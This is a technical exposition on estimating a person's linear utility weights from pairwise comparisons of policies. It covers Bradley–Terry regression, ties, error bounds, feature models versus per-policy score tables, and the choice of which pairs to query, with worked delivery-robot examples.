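With so few answers, λ largely determines how confident the predictions are. As answers accumulate, the likelihood grows while the penalty stays the same, so λ matters less. Zhu and colleagues instead limit the length of θ to a fixed maximum B. This also guarantees a finite estimate, but the designer often has no information for setting such a limit, as Bong and Rinaldo note for per-item scores.

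### What comparisons cannot reveal

More data doesn't always help, because some properties of a person's utility, such as its overall level, don't affect comparisons between robots. These comparisons depend only on differences in utility, so a person who likes all the robots can give the same answers as one who would rather have no robot at all. Telling them apart would require a comparison with the option of having no robot.

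The weight of a feature that never differs within a pair is also unknown. Zhu and colleagues give an example with two options whose feature vectors are (1, 1) and (1, 0). The difference is (0, 1), so updates never change the first weight. If it starts at zero, it will still be zero after a thousand answers, which is easy to misread as evidence that the person doesn't care about that feature. The error shows up only when the software generates a policy that differs on it.

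When features always move together, as tree depth and number of leaves did in the earlier example, we can estimate only their combined effect from comparisons. To estimate each weight separately, the matrix whose rows are the feature differences of the comparisons must have rank d, meaning that no column is a weighted sum of the others. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) gives a version of this condition for models that combine feature weights with a separate score for each item. According to Fang and colleagues, these models need further constraints because the separate scores can absorb the effect of any feature that stays fixed for an item.

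Regularisation produces a unique answer even when the data don't determine one. In the example of depth and leaves, a ridge penalty selects (−1, −1) from the weights that fit equally well, because it has the smallest sum of squares. The even split comes from the penalty and is not evidence of how the person weighs the two features.

Comparisons can't separate the scale of θ from β, so the regression estimates only the product βθ. The usual solution is to fix the scale by convention. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) requires nonnegative weights that sum to 1. If weights can be negative, their absolute values can sum to 1 instead, as in the simulated users of Milani and colleagues. The estimate (1.49, −0.50) then becomes (0.75, −0.25) with β = 1.98. Zhu and colleagues also require the weights to sum to zero. This removes the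 arbitrary constant from a table of per-item scores, but with real features it would rule out a person who values both speed and smoothness.

Because of this ambiguity, a person with larger estimated weights than another doesn't necessarily have stronger feelings and may instead answer more consistently. Milani and colleagues therefore judge their estimates by cosine similarity, which measures how closely the directions of two weight vectors match and ignores their lengths.

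A learner can also predict answers well with the wrong weights. Ge and colleagues show that when the learner can't choose which pairs it sees, it can efficiently learn to predict error-free answers, but for many sources of pairs it can't recover the weights. Letting the learner choose the pairs removes this obstacle.

### One estimate, a posterior or several estimates

Maximum likelihood gives a single estimate θ̂ with very little computation. The curvature of the log-likelihood also gives standard errors, but these are unreliable when there are few answers and don't exist under separation.

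A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the weights θ before any answers. After each answer, it multiplies the probability of each possible θ by the probability of that answer given θ, then rescales the results to sum to 1 to get the posterior distribution. If the prior for each weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/λ, the most probable θ under the posterior is the ridge estimate with penalty λ. The choice of λ therefore reflects how large the designer expects the weights to be. With λ = 1 and standardised features, the designer expects a change of one standard deviation in a feature to typically shift a 50 percent preference to about 73 percent or 27 percent.

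The full posterior has no simple formula, so the learner has to approximate it. The Laplace approximation, which Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, use, replaces the posterior with a normal distribution centred on its highest point. The covariance is the inverse of the curvature matrix H, which for a ridge penalty is

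H = λI + Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ.

For the two answers in the worked example and λ = 1, this gives weights of 0.31 and −0.31, each with a standard deviation of 0.97. The prior standard deviation was 1, so the two answers have barely reduced the uncertainty. The smoothness weight has a 37 percent chance of being positive. The prediction for the new pair is still 0.53, but its 95 percent interval runs from 0.30 to 0.75.

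Cercola and colleagues work with a language model. H for all its parameters would be too large to store, so they apply the method only to the last layer, which has about 512 parameters. With four policy features, H is a four-by-four matrix and takes almost no time to invert. Cercola and colleagues compared their method with a Gaussian process, a model that doesn't assume a linear utility but whose computation grows with the cube of the number of comparisons. On a ten-dimensional test problem, the Gaussian process ran out of memory after 650 comparisons, while their method completed all 4,000.

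The alternative to the Laplace approximation is to draw many samples of θ from the posterior, as the APReL library of Bıyık and colleagues does. Samples can represent a skewed posterior, which is common after a few one-sided answers, but the learner has to redraw or reweight them as answers come in.

Milani and colleagues keep three estimates in parallel. Each starts from a different guess, is updated from the same answers with the one-step update, and counts equally in choosing the final policy. In their simulations, the estimates moved quickly towards the true weights over the first comparisons and then levelled off. The spread between the estimates is a rough sign of uncertainty. If a feature never differs between the compared policies, the estimates keep their different starting values for its weight, which correctly indicates that no comparison has tested it. For other features, however,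 the spread depends on the starting guesses and the step size as well as on the answers, and three estimates are too few to give a 95 percent interval. The updates take little computation. Most of the time goes into running a separate evolutionary search for each estimate, which takes about a minute.

| Approach | Result | Information on uncertainty | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | One θ̂, infinite under separation | Standard errors, unreliable with few answers | Lowest |
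| Ridge estimate with Laplace approximation | A finite θ̂ and a covariance matrix | Approximate intervals for weights and predictions | Inverting one d × d matrix |
| Posterior samples | Many plausible values of θ | Intervals that allow for a lopsided posterior | Repeated sampling |
| Parallel estimates | A few values of θ̂ | Disagreement, without probabilities | One update per estimate, plus any separate searches |

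For a short list of features, the ridge estimate with a Laplace approximation is a sensible default. It takes only slightly more computation than maximum likelihood and shows which weights are still very uncertain.

### "No preference" answers

Sometimes a person can't or won't choose between two policies. If the comparison requires an answer anyway, the answer is close to random, and *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) finds that a reward learned from such data misstates how strong the preferences are.

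If the learner offers a "no preference" button, it can count each press as half a win and half a loss by setting o = 0.5 in the update. In the worked example, a "no preference" answer to the new pair would change the weights by (0.5 − 0.534) × (0.5, 0.1), or about (−0.017, −0.003), which moves the prediction closer to 0.5. Butler and Whelan say this way of counting ties can work well for estimating strengths, but not probabilities.

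A model proposed by Davidson in 1970, which they also describe, treats "no preference" as a third outcome:

P(no preference) = ν / (exp(θ·x/2) + exp(−θ·x/2) + ν).

Replacing the ν in the numerator with exp(θ·x/2) gives the probability that the person chooses the first policy, and replacing it with exp(−θ·x/2) gives the probability that they choose the second. ν sets how often the person declines to choose, and the learner estimates it along with the weights. With ν = 1 and a utility difference of 2, the person picks the better policy 67 percent of the time, the worse one 9 percent, and neither 24 percent.

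In this example, the better policy wins 88 percent of the answers that express a preference, exactly as in the Bradley–Terry model. Discarding the other answers therefore introduces no bias, but it wastes information. Counting them as half-wins lowers the better policy's share to 79 percent, which corresponds to a utility difference of 1.31 instead of 2. Differences of 1 and 4 shrink to 0.66 and 2.52. All three shrink by roughly a third, so half-wins distort the scale of the weights much more than their ratios. Deciding these answers by coin flip has the same effect on average but adds noise.

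Discarding the "no preference" answers can, however, distort the estimated utilities. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) compares Davidson's model with an older one by Rao and Kupper, which shifts the logistic curve so that a policy needs a larger lead to win. If the shift is 0.5, discarding these answers causes a utility difference of 1 to be estimated as 1.23.

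In both models, "no preference" is most likely when the utilities are close, but people may also decline to choose because they feel torn. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) argues that forced choices hide whether the person found a comparison clear, serious but conflicted, or too unimportant to matter. A single "no preference" button still doesn't distinguish the last two. Someone who can't decide between a much faster robot and a much safer one is not indifferent, so it is better to offer "about the same" and "I can't decide" as separate answers and treat only "about the same" as evidence of equal utility. Bıyık and colleagues also report that learning became more efficient when people could answer "About Equal" and the learner used those answers.

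### Reading the weights

The ratio of two weights gives the rate at which the person would trade one feature for the other. With weights of 0.1 per metre covered and −1 per jolt, the person would accept one more jolt in return for 10 more metres. This rate doesn't depend on β or on the choice of units. If the designer measures distance in kilometres, the weight becomes 100 per kilometre, and the person would accept one more jolt for 0.01 more kilometres, which is still 10 metres.

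A single weight has no such meaning, because its size depends on the feature's units, as with the lender's weight on approvals. How much a feature matters to a decision depends on its weight multiplied by how much the feature varies between the available policies. If the policies cover between 40 and 46 metres and cause between one and six jolts, distance can change the utility by 0.6 and jolts by 5, so jolts decide most choices. If they cover between 10 and 100 metres, distance can change the utility by 9 and matters more than jolts, even though the person's preferences are the same.

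The exchange rate also assumes that everything else stays equal, including properties nobody measured. If faster robots are also louder and loudness is not a feature, the weight on speed partly reflects the person's dislike of noise.

The ratio of two weights can be far less certain than the weights themselves. Suppose the weight of 0.1 per metre has a standard error of 0.05, and treat the weight on jolts as exact. The 95 percent interval for the weight on metres runs from 0.002 to 0.198, so one jolt might be worth anywhere from about 5 metres to 500. A learner with posterior samples can compute the ratio for each sample and report the resulting range, which conveys this uncertainty better than a single estimate of 10 metres per jolt.

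## How features share information between policies, and what that saves

Each answer changes the weights used to score every policy. When a person compares two delivery robots, the learner also revises its estimates for robots the person has never seen, so a feature model can need far fewer comparisons than a table with a separate score for each policy. Sharing weights also spreads mistakes, and a missing feature can distort the scores of many policies.

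### The table as a linear model

A table of per-policy scores is the same regression with one indicator per policy, so we can compare how a single answer affects both models. For the four robots A to D, the table's feature vectors are (1, 0, 0, 0) for A, (0, 1, 0, 0) for B, and so on.

Suppose the person prefers C to A. In the table, the feature difference f_C − f_A is (−1, 0, 1, 0). A one-step update with α = 1, starting from zero, raises C's score by 0.5, lowers A's by 0.5 and leaves B and D alone. With speed and smoothness as the features, the difference is (−0.6, 0.8), and the same update gives θ̂ = (−0.3, 0.4). These weights score all four robots:

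| Policy | Speed | Smoothness | Score in the table | Score from the features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.23 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.27 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.08 |

The feature model places B and D between A and C, which is correct under the true weights of 2 and 4. It also puts B slightly above D, although their true utilities are equal, and later answers will have to correct this.

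Information can also spread through a table, as in Bradley's taste test, but only along chains of comparisons. Robot D therefore keeps its starting score until someone compares it with another robot.

The feature model has fewer numbers to estimate than a table of scores because it restricts which scores the policies can have. A table allows any list of N scores, of which N − 1 are free. The feature model allows only lists that some choice of d weights can produce. With 200 policies and 4 features, the model has 4 numbers to estimate, compared with 199 for the table. Each added feature loosens the restriction. With 199 features that vary independently across the policies, the model can reproduce any table, but it has just as many numbers to estimate.

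### How far an answer reaches

The Bayesian version of the model shows which policies an answer affects. Suppose that before any answers, the weights are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1/λ, the prior that corresponds to a ridge penalty. For two policies with feature vectors f and f′, the covariance of their utilities is

Cov(θ·f, θ·f′) = E[(θ·f)(θ·f′)] = (f·f′)/λ.

The last step holds because the expected product of two different weights is zero, so only the terms that pair a weight with itself remain. With indicator features, f·f′ is zero for any two different policies. Therefore, in a table with this prior, knowing one policy's utility doesn't help predict another's.

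The same product determines how an answer changes a third policy's score. After a comparison of π₁ and π₂, the one-step update changes the score of a policy with features f′ by

α(o − p)(f₁·f′ − f₂·f′).

For robot D, the product with the winner C is 0.60 and the product with the loser A is 0.76. Multiplying the difference, −0.16, by 0.5 gives the −0.08 in the table above.

The dot product f·f′ differs from similarity in the everyday sense, so "similar policies get similar scores" is not quite accurate as a summary. In the table below, features are standardised so that 0 is the average, and the learner has found that policy π is one unit better than expected.

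| Features of π | Features of π′ | f·f′ | Change in the estimate for π′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (2, 2) | 4 | +2 |
| (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | −2 | −1 |
| (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the estimate for π′ changes more than the estimate for π because every feature value of π′ is twice as large. The policies in the second row have opposite features, so evidence that raises the estimate for one lowers the estimate for the other by the same amount. The policies in the last row are equally fast, but learning about one doesn't change the estimate for the other. If π is better than expected, speed and smoothness may both be worth more than the learner had estimated. For π′, the higher value of speed raises the estimate and the higher value of smoothness lowers it by the same amount.

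Policies that behave very differently can also share all their information, as when two robots take different routes through the building with equal speed and smoothness. Conversely, changing one test near the top of a decision tree can greatly alter the policy's features, even though the old and new trees look almost the same.

The product f·f′ depends on each feature's zero point and units. For two comparisons with feature differences x and x′, the relevant product is x·x′, which still depends on the units but not on the zero points, which cancel in the subtraction.

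A kernel is a function that gives the assumed covariance for each pair of policies. The everyday notion of similarity corresponds to a different kernel from the linear model's, commonly exp(−‖f − f′‖²/2), which shrinks as the distance between the feature vectors grows. For policies at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), it equals 0.018, so evidence about one hardly affects the estimate for the other. Under the linear model, the two estimates move by equal amounts in opposite directions. A distance-based kernel can fit a curved utility but needs comparisons throughout the feature space. The linear model can learn about slow robots from fast ones, but it can be wrong if an extra tenth of speed matters more to the person when the robot is slow.

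### How the error falls with more comparisons

Zhu and colleagues prove how fast the maximum likelihood estimate improves if utility really is linear, answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, and features and weights are limited in size. With probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ ≤ C · √((d + log(1/δ)) / m).

On the left, Σ is a matrix, the average of xxᵀ over the m comparisons. The norm ‖v‖_Σ is the square root of vᵀΣv. Multiplying it out gives

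‖θ̂ − θ*‖²_Σ = average of [(θ̂ − θ*)·x]² over the m comparisons.

The quantity in square brackets is the error in the estimated utility difference for one pair, so the left-hand side of the bound is a typical error across the pairs that the person compared. If that typical error is 0.1 and two policies are equally good, the predicted chance of choosing either one will typically be within about 2.5 percentage points of 50 percent.

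The number of comparisons m is inside a square root, so halving the error takes four times as many answers. Doubling the number of features takes at most about twice as many answers for the same error. Requiring more confidence increases the bound on the error slowly, through the term log(1/δ). For d = 4, going from 95 to 99.9 percent confidence raises d + log(1/δ) from 7.0 to 10.9, which increases the bound by a quarter.

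The constant C hides a dependence on how lopsided the comparisons can be. In the full version of the bound, the error is proportional to 1/γ, with

γ = 1/(2 + exp(LB) + exp(−LB)).

L is the greatest length of a feature vector and B the greatest length of the weight vector, so no policy's utility can exceed LB. Raising LB from 1 to 3 lowers γ from 0.20 to 0.045. The bound then requires about 19 times as many comparisons, because predictable answers add little information. The bound assumes every comparison is as lopsided as possible, so it overestimates the number needed when most pairs are close in utility.

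The guarantee does not depend on N, the number of policies, so it is the same whether the compared policies come from a set of ten or from a program that generates them without limit.

Simulations support the dependence on the number of features. In *High-dimensional covariate-assisted ranking*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) simulated comparisons of 300 items with 1,000 candidate features, only some of which affected the outcome. Once at least six features mattered, the error in the weights grew roughly with the square root of their number. Their method uses a lasso penalty. The usual error rate for a lasso without separate item scores depends on the number of candidates only through a logarithm, so going from 100 candidates to 1,000 raises it by about 22 percent if the number of relevant features stays the same. A designer who is unsure which features matter can therefore include more candidates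 than the factor d suggests, provided that few of them matter.

A model with a small error in utility can still pick the worse policy in some pairs. Ge and colleagues prove that, under Bradley–Terry noise, no method can efficiently learn to avoid such mistakes for every possible source of pairs, because a source might produce only near-ties. If two policies differ by 0.02 in utility, the better one wins 50.5 percent of the time, and telling them apart with 95 percent confidence would take about 38,000 answers to the same question. This hardly matters for choosing a policy, since picking the worse of the two loses only 0.02 in utility.

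### When the weights themselves stay uncertain

The bound covers the kinds of difference the person has seen. Each eigenvalue of Σ measures how much the compared pairs varied in one direction of the feature space, so a very small eigenvalue means that they hardly varied in that direction.

Take tree depth and number of leaves, both standardised. Suppose that in half the pairs the feature difference is (1, 0.9), and in the other half it is (0.9, 1). Then

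Σ = [0.905 0.900; 0.900 0.905],

where the semicolon separates the rows. Its eigenvalues are 1.805, for pairs in which depth and leaves increase together, and 0.005, for pairs in which one increases while the other decreases. If the true weights are (−1, −1) and the estimate is (0, −2), both weights are wrong by 1. Yet the predicted utility difference is wrong by only 0.1 for every pair in the data, and ‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ is 0.1 as well.

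In general, the ordinary length of the error is bounded by

‖θ̂ − θ*‖ ≤ ‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ / √(smallest eigenvalue of Σ).

In the example, this is 0.1/√0.005 = 1.41, which is exactly the length of the error (1, −1). If an eigenvalue is zero, the data place no limit on the error in that direction.

Whether this matters depends on which policies the learner later scores. For a new pair with feature difference z, the error in the predicted utility difference is at most ‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ · √(zᵀΣ⁻¹z). If the new pair differs by one unit in both depth and leaves, the square root is 1.05, and the prediction is about as good as for the compared pairs. If the pair differs by one unit in depth alone, the square root is 10, and the error can reach 1. Sharing information through features therefore works poorly when a program starts to generate trees whose depth and leaves no longer vary together.

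Kadıoğlu, Tian and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sample Complexity of Rank Regression from Pairwise Comparisons*, study a simple estimator for items with normally distributed features. For this estimator, the number of comparisons that guarantees a given accuracy is inversely proportional to the smallest eigenvalue of the feature covariance, so halving that eigenvalue doubles the number.

The number of comparisons that Kadıoğlu and colleagues give also grows almost in proportion to N. This doesn't contradict the result of Zhu and colleagues, because the two analyses treat the compared pairs differently. Kadıoğlu and colleagues draw the items at random and reuse them in many pairs, so their proof has to allow for dependence between comparisons that share an item. Zhu and colleagues take the pairs as given, so only the answers are random. Kadıoğlu and colleagues also show only that this number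 is sufficient, not that it is necessary, so their result isn't evidence that a feature model needs more comparisons whenever there are more policies.

### The same calculation for separate scores

A table is a linear model with indicator features, so the same kind of bound should hold with N in place of d. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) had already proved that for N items with separate scores, the mean squared error in the score differences, taken over the compared pairs, is of order N/m. It also shows that no estimator can improve on this by more than a constant factor if it has to work for every possible list of scores within a fixed range. A better way of fitting the table therefore won't make it as accurate as the feature model, which does better only because it excludes most of those lists.

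Both results measure the error across the compared pairs, so we can put them side by side. For a mean squared error of 0.05, and with all constants set to 1:

| Model | Mean squared error | Comparisons for an error of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 features | 4/m | 80 |
| 200 separate scores | 200/m | 4,000 |

The feature model needs about 50 times fewer comparisons, based on the ratio 200/4. The true ratio depends on the constants, which the theory does not specify, and on which pairs the person compares. Shah and colleagues simulated a closely related measure, the total squared error over all scores, and found that the constant for N²/m was between 0 and 9.

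The choice of pairs can make the table much worse than this. Suppose the learner arranges 200 about equally good policies in a chain and compares only neighbours, dividing the comparisons equally among the 199 links. The estimated difference between the two ends is the sum of 199 estimates, so their errors add up. If the learner instead compares every policy with one reference policy, any two of the others are only two links apart. For the same total number of comparisons, the variance of the estimated difference between the end policies is about 100 times larger with the chain than with the reference design. Shah and colleagues prove that the total squared error grows as N²/m with the reference design, which is the best possible rate, and at least as fast as N³/m with a chain in the worst case. A feature model needs no chain or reference policy, because it can estimate its weights from pairs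 that have no policy in common, as long as the feature differences vary enough.

The infinite scores that Bong and Rinaldo describe for undefeated policies are also common when each policy has only a few comparisons. Suppose a person makes 500 comparisons among 200 equally good policies, with each policy appearing in five. By luck, about six policies will win all five and about six will lose all five. With the same 500 answers, a feature model with four weights has 125 answers per weight.

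Richer answers would not remove the difference between the models. Shah and colleagues find that with numerical ratings, the error depends on the number of items and answers in the same way as with pairwise comparisons, and only the constant changes. The same holds if people pick the best of several items, as long as the number of items shown is small.

Features also help a learner that puts policies to use while it is still learning. In this problem, called a dueling bandit, the learner selects two policies in each of T rounds and observes which one the person prefers. Regret is the total utility lost compared with using the best available policy throughout. For a linear utility over d features, Saha's *Optimal Algorithms for Stochastic Contextual Preference Bandits* (2021) shows that the best achievable regret grows like √(dT), apart from logarithmic factors. With indicator features, one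 for each of N policies, this becomes √(NT). For 4 features and 200 policies, the second expression is √50, or about 7, times the first. Average regret per round shrinks like √(d/T), so a learner with indicator features would need about 50 times as many rounds to bring it down to the same level.

### The price of a missing feature

All these savings assume that the features capture everything that matters to the person. If they don't, even the best weights leave an error, with mean square b² over the compared pairs. More answers bring the weights closer to their best values but do not reduce b².

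The table has no such remaining error, because it has a separate score for every policy. It starts out far behind and keeps improving. Using the same unit constants, and 199 free numbers for the table, the mean squared errors are

feature model: 4/m + b²

table: 199/m.

They are equal when m = 195/b². For b² = 0.05, this is 3,900 comparisons:

| Comparisons | Feature model | Table |
|---|---|---|
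| 100 | 0.090 | 1.990 |
| 1,000 | 0.054 | 0.199 |
| 3,900 | 0.051 | 0.051 |
| 10,000 | 0.050 | 0.020 |

This example illustrates the trade-off but doesn't give a rule for when to switch, because the constants could be several times larger or smaller and may differ between the two models. At ten seconds per answer, 3,900 comparisons would take one person almost 11 hours, so the feature model would be the better choice for most individual users. A company that pools answers from thousands of customers could collect more than that in a day, but it would have to assume that they all want the same thing.

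A small omission can produce an error of b² = 0.05. Suppose the person also cares about how loud the robots are, and loudness is unrelated to the features in the model. Two randomly chosen robots differ in loudness by about 1.4 standard deviations (the root mean square), so a weight of 0.16 per standard deviation gives b² = (0.16 × 1.4)², or about 0.05. The model would typically misjudge a utility difference by 0.22, predicting 56 or 44 percent when the true probability is 50 percent. If the omitted feature mattered more and b² were 0.5, the table would become as accurate as the model after 390 comparisons.

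The calculation also assumes a fixed set of policies. If the software generates another 200 trees, the table has 399 free numbers, and for b² = 0.05 the crossing point moves to 7,900 comparisons. If a program adds policies faster than the person can compare them, the number of comparisons will never reach the crossing point. Milani and colleagues work in this situation and assume that the features are sufficient, which sets b² to zero. When that assumption is doubtful and the set of policies is fixed, a model that combines features with a separate score for each policy could be a compromise.

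### Evidence on options nobody has compared

The bounds hold when the model is correct. Experiments and forecasts are needed to test whether the shared weights predict people's choices when a policy is new.

McFadden's forecast for BART is the classic case. No commuter could have chosen the rail line before it opened, so a table of scores for the existing ways to travel would have given no forecast for it. McFadden used attributes of the journey instead, and his forecast came close, though partly because its errors cancelled. He was also predicting the behaviour of a whole population, which is easier than predicting one person's choice between two policies.

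Kadıoğlu and colleagues cite a more extreme example, in which Yıldız and co-authors trained a neural network with 5.9 million parameters on comparisons among just 80 images. Those images form only 3,160 different pairs, far fewer than the number of parameters. On test images, the network reached an AUC of 0.92, meaning that it ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 92 percent of the time. This supports the idea that comparisons can generalise to new items, but it is weaker support for a short list of interpretable features, because the network could use anything in the images.

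*Active Offline Policy Selection* (Konyushkova, Chen and colleagues, 2021) shares information between reinforcement learning policies without using human preferences. It addresses the case where many policies have been trained but only a few can be run. The method first estimates each policy's performance from recorded data. It then uses a kernel that treats policies as similar if they choose similar actions in the same states, so each trial run also updates the estimates for similar policies. This worked better than using only recorded data or only trial runs, including in tests with real robots. The feedback was a numerical score for each run, so the experiments support sharing information between policies but do not show that people's preferences follow the same kernel. A kernel based on actions would also miss the size of a decision tree, which a person may care about even if the actions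 are identical.

Horse racing allows a more direct test of adding features to a table, though finishing orders take the place of human preferences. Liu and colleagues used 1,114 races in Hong Kong with 1,796 horses. Their features included a horse's recent form, the weight it carried and the record of its jockey, and interactions brought the list to 2,879. They fitted three models to the first 885 races and predicted the winners of the remaining 229:

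| Model | Share of winners predicted | Number of races |
|---|---|---|
| One score per horse | 16.59% | 38 |
| Scores plus features selected by a lasso | 19.21% | 44 |
| Scores plus all features | 16.16% | 37 |

Adding the 103 features that the lasso kept let the model pick six more winners in 229 races. Chance alone could produce a difference of about that size, so this is encouraging but weak evidence that the features help. The evidence against using all the features is stronger. The model with all of them fitted the training races best, but its negative log-likelihood on the test races was 49.2, against 24.8 with the selected features. When features far outnumber races, they no longer restrict the scores and so lose their advantage. Liu and colleagues do not report the accuracy of a model with features and no horse scores, so the experiment can't show whether a short list of features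 could replace the table of horse scores.

The experiments of Milani and colleagues do not settle this question for policies either. They compare their method with one that picks the tree with the highest reward and ignores preferences, and with another that keeps the current favourite and compares it with a random challenger. Neither baseline estimates a score for each policy. A direct test would fit a feature model and a table to the same answers, then predict new comparisons, including some between policies absent from the earlier ones. For those policies the table can only predict 50 percent, so any accuracy above chance would be due to the features. On pairs of familiar policies, the table should eventually predict better than the feature model if the features leave something out. The number of answers this takes would give a measured value to replace the illustration's 3,900.

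## Choosing which policies to compare and how to show them

A person will answer only so many comparisons, so the learner should choose pairs that reveal a lot about the weights over pairs whose answers it could have predicted. It also has to choose how to show each policy, because the same person may answer differently when shown a table of features, a recording of a run or a decision tree.

### How an answer narrows down the weights

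Suppose for now that the person never makes a mistake. If they prefer π₁ to π₂, then the true weights θ* satisfy θ*·x > 0, where x = f₁ − f₂. The equation θ·x = 0 describes a plane through the origin in the space of weights, and the person's answer shows which side of it θ* is on. The version space is the set of weight vectors consistent with every answer so far.

With two features, this reduces to a search along a line. Let the weights be nonnegative and sum to 1, with t as the weight on speed and 1 − t as the weight on smoothness. Robots C and D have equal utility when 0.3t + 0.9(1 − t) = 0.8t + 0.4(1 − t), which gives t = 0.5. A person with a lower t prefers C, and one with a higher t prefers D. Every pair of the delivery robots has such a threshold:

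| Pair | Threshold for t | Preferred below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| B and D | 0.33 | B |
| C and D | 0.50 | C |
| A and B, A and C, B and C | 0.57 | The smoother robot |
| A and D | 0.75 | D |

Before the person answers any questions, t could be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the pair C and D splits this range in half. If the person prefers C, t is below 0.5, and the learner can predict every remaining answer except the one for B and D. Two questions therefore settle all six pairs. A learner that asked about A and B and then about A and C would waste its second question, because A, B and C lie on a straight line in feature space and every pair among them offers the same trade-off.

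With three features, the version space starts as a triangle, and each answer cuts it along a line. The best pair is still one whose cut passes near the middle, because that splits the remaining weight vectors most evenly between the two possible answers.

### Pairs in which one policy dominates

Robot E has a speed of 0.2 and a smoothness of 0.4. Robot B is better on both features, with a speed of 0.6 and a smoothness of 0.5. Every nonnegative weight vector therefore ranks B above E, so if answers have no noise, asking a person to compare the two robots rules out none of those vectors.

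In Ge and colleagues' counterexample, one policy in each pair beats the other on every feature. A person who cares only about speed has weights (1, 0), and one who cares only about smoothness has weights (0, 1). Both prefer the same policy in every pair, although their weights are √2 apart. Any estimate is therefore at least about 0.71 away from one of the two weight vectors, however many answers the learner collects.

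The argument assumes that the weights are nonnegative. If they can also be negative, choosing B rules out the possibility that the person dislikes both speed and smoothness.

Bradley–Terry noise also changes the conclusion, because the person now sometimes picks E, and how often depends on the weights. If β is 6, someone who cares only about speed would choose B 92 percent of the time, since the utility difference is 0.4 and 6 × 0.4 = 2.4. Someone who cares only about smoothness would choose B 65 percent of the time, and someone with weights of 1/3 on speed and 2/3 on smoothness would choose it 77 percent of the time. If the learner has dominated pairs with feature differences in different directions, it can use logistic regression to estimate βθ without knowing β.

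Ge and colleagues point out that noise with a known structure can add information. However, it all comes from how often the person picks the worse robot. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that this frequency depends only on the utility difference, but someone who sees a table in which B wins on every row will probably almost never choose E, so the model would overestimate the weights. Learners should therefore avoid dominated pairs when the direction of each feature is clear.

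### Predicting answers and recovering weights

A learner with only dominated pairs can predict every answer from its source and still know nothing about the weights. Ge and colleagues therefore treat prediction and weight recovery as separate goals. They measure prediction by how often the estimated utility picks the wrong policy in new pairs from the same source, and weight recovery by the distance between θ̂ and θ*. Their results depend on whether the learner can choose the pairs and whether the answers are noisy:

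| Pairs and answers | Predicting answers | Recovering the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied pairs, no noise | Efficient for every source | Impossible for some sources |
| Supplied pairs, Bradley–Terry noise | Efficient if near-ties are rare enough | Efficient if the pairs vary enough in every direction |
| Chosen pairs, no noise | Efficient | Efficient, by binary search |
| Chosen pairs, Bradley–Terry noise | Efficient | Efficient, by repeating questions |

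Without noise, the number of supplied pairs needed for prediction grows like (d + log(1/δ))/ε, where d is the number of features, ε is the acceptable share of wrong predictions and δ is the chance of missing that target. With four features, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, this gives 140 pairs if the unknown constant is 1. The result holds for every source of pairs, including the one in the counterexample. With noise, the pairs have to be spread out so that near-ties are uncommon. The covariance bound is the positive result for recovering weights under noise, and Ge and colleagues extend it to a wider class of noise models.

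Choosing the pairs helps most when there is no noise. Because the weights are nonnegative and sum to 1, the learner has d − 1 directions to search. In each direction, it repeatedly constructs a pair whose plane cuts the version space in half, and keeps the half that agrees with the human's answer. It moves to the next direction when the remaining width is at most 2ε/√(d − 1). At the end, the version space is a box in which every point is within ε of the centre.

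The method needs at most a constant times d log(√d/ε) comparisons. For four features and ε = 0.05, the width in each of the three directions has to shrink from at most 1.41 to 0.058. Five halvings per direction are enough, for a total of 15 comparisons. Halving ε adds only three more.

### Why noise removes much of this advantage

A binary search permanently discards half of the version space after every answer, so one wrong answer can eliminate the true weights. Ge and colleagues therefore ask each question many times and follow the majority. If the votes are almost evenly split, the true weights must be close to the plane, so the algorithm stops searching in that direction.

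The trouble is that as the search closes in on the true weights, its questions become near-ties. With β = 1, a correct majority with 95 percent probability requires:

| Utility difference | Correct answers | Repetitions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 11 |
| 0.3 | 57% | About 120 |
| 0.15 | 54% | About 480 |

For a small utility difference z, the better policy wins with probability of about 1/2 + z/4, and the number of repetitions grows like 1/(z/4)², so halving the difference quadruples the repetitions. The smallest difference the algorithm has to resolve is ε/√(d − 1), so each question needs about 16(d − 1)/ε² repetitions, apart from constants and a logarithmic factor. In their proof for the Bradley–Terry case, Ge and colleagues state slower growth, like √d/ε. This rate does not follow from their general theorem, but their conclusion that the total is polynomial still holds.

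Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many answers, as it does with supplied pairs that vary in every direction, so the number of answers needed no longer grows only logarithmically. Repeating a question also works poorly with people, because they remember their earlier answers. It is better to ask about different pairs with similar trade-offs and fit the regression to all the answers, so that later answers can correct a mistake.

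### Rules for choosing the next pair

A learner that allows for mistakes can use its posterior over the weights to score possible questions. Suppose the posterior contains only two equally likely weight vectors, (4, 2) for someone who prefers speed and (2, 4) for someone who prefers smoothness. In practice, the learner would use many samples from the posterior.

Volume removal chooses the pair that is guaranteed to remove the most probability. The removed volume is the total probability lost in the Bayesian update before rescaling. The learner can't know the answer in advance, so it scores each pair by the smaller of the two possible losses. For C and D, the two candidates choose C with probabilities of 0.27 and 0.73, which average 0.5, so either answer removes half the probability.

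Information gain measures how much the answer is expected to reduce the uncertainty about the weights. If p is a candidate's probability of choosing the first policy, the gain is

H(average of p) − average of H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

H measures how unpredictable a yes-or-no answer is, from 0 bits for a sure answer to 1 bit for a coin flip. The gain is high when the learner can't predict the answer but could if it knew which candidate was correct.

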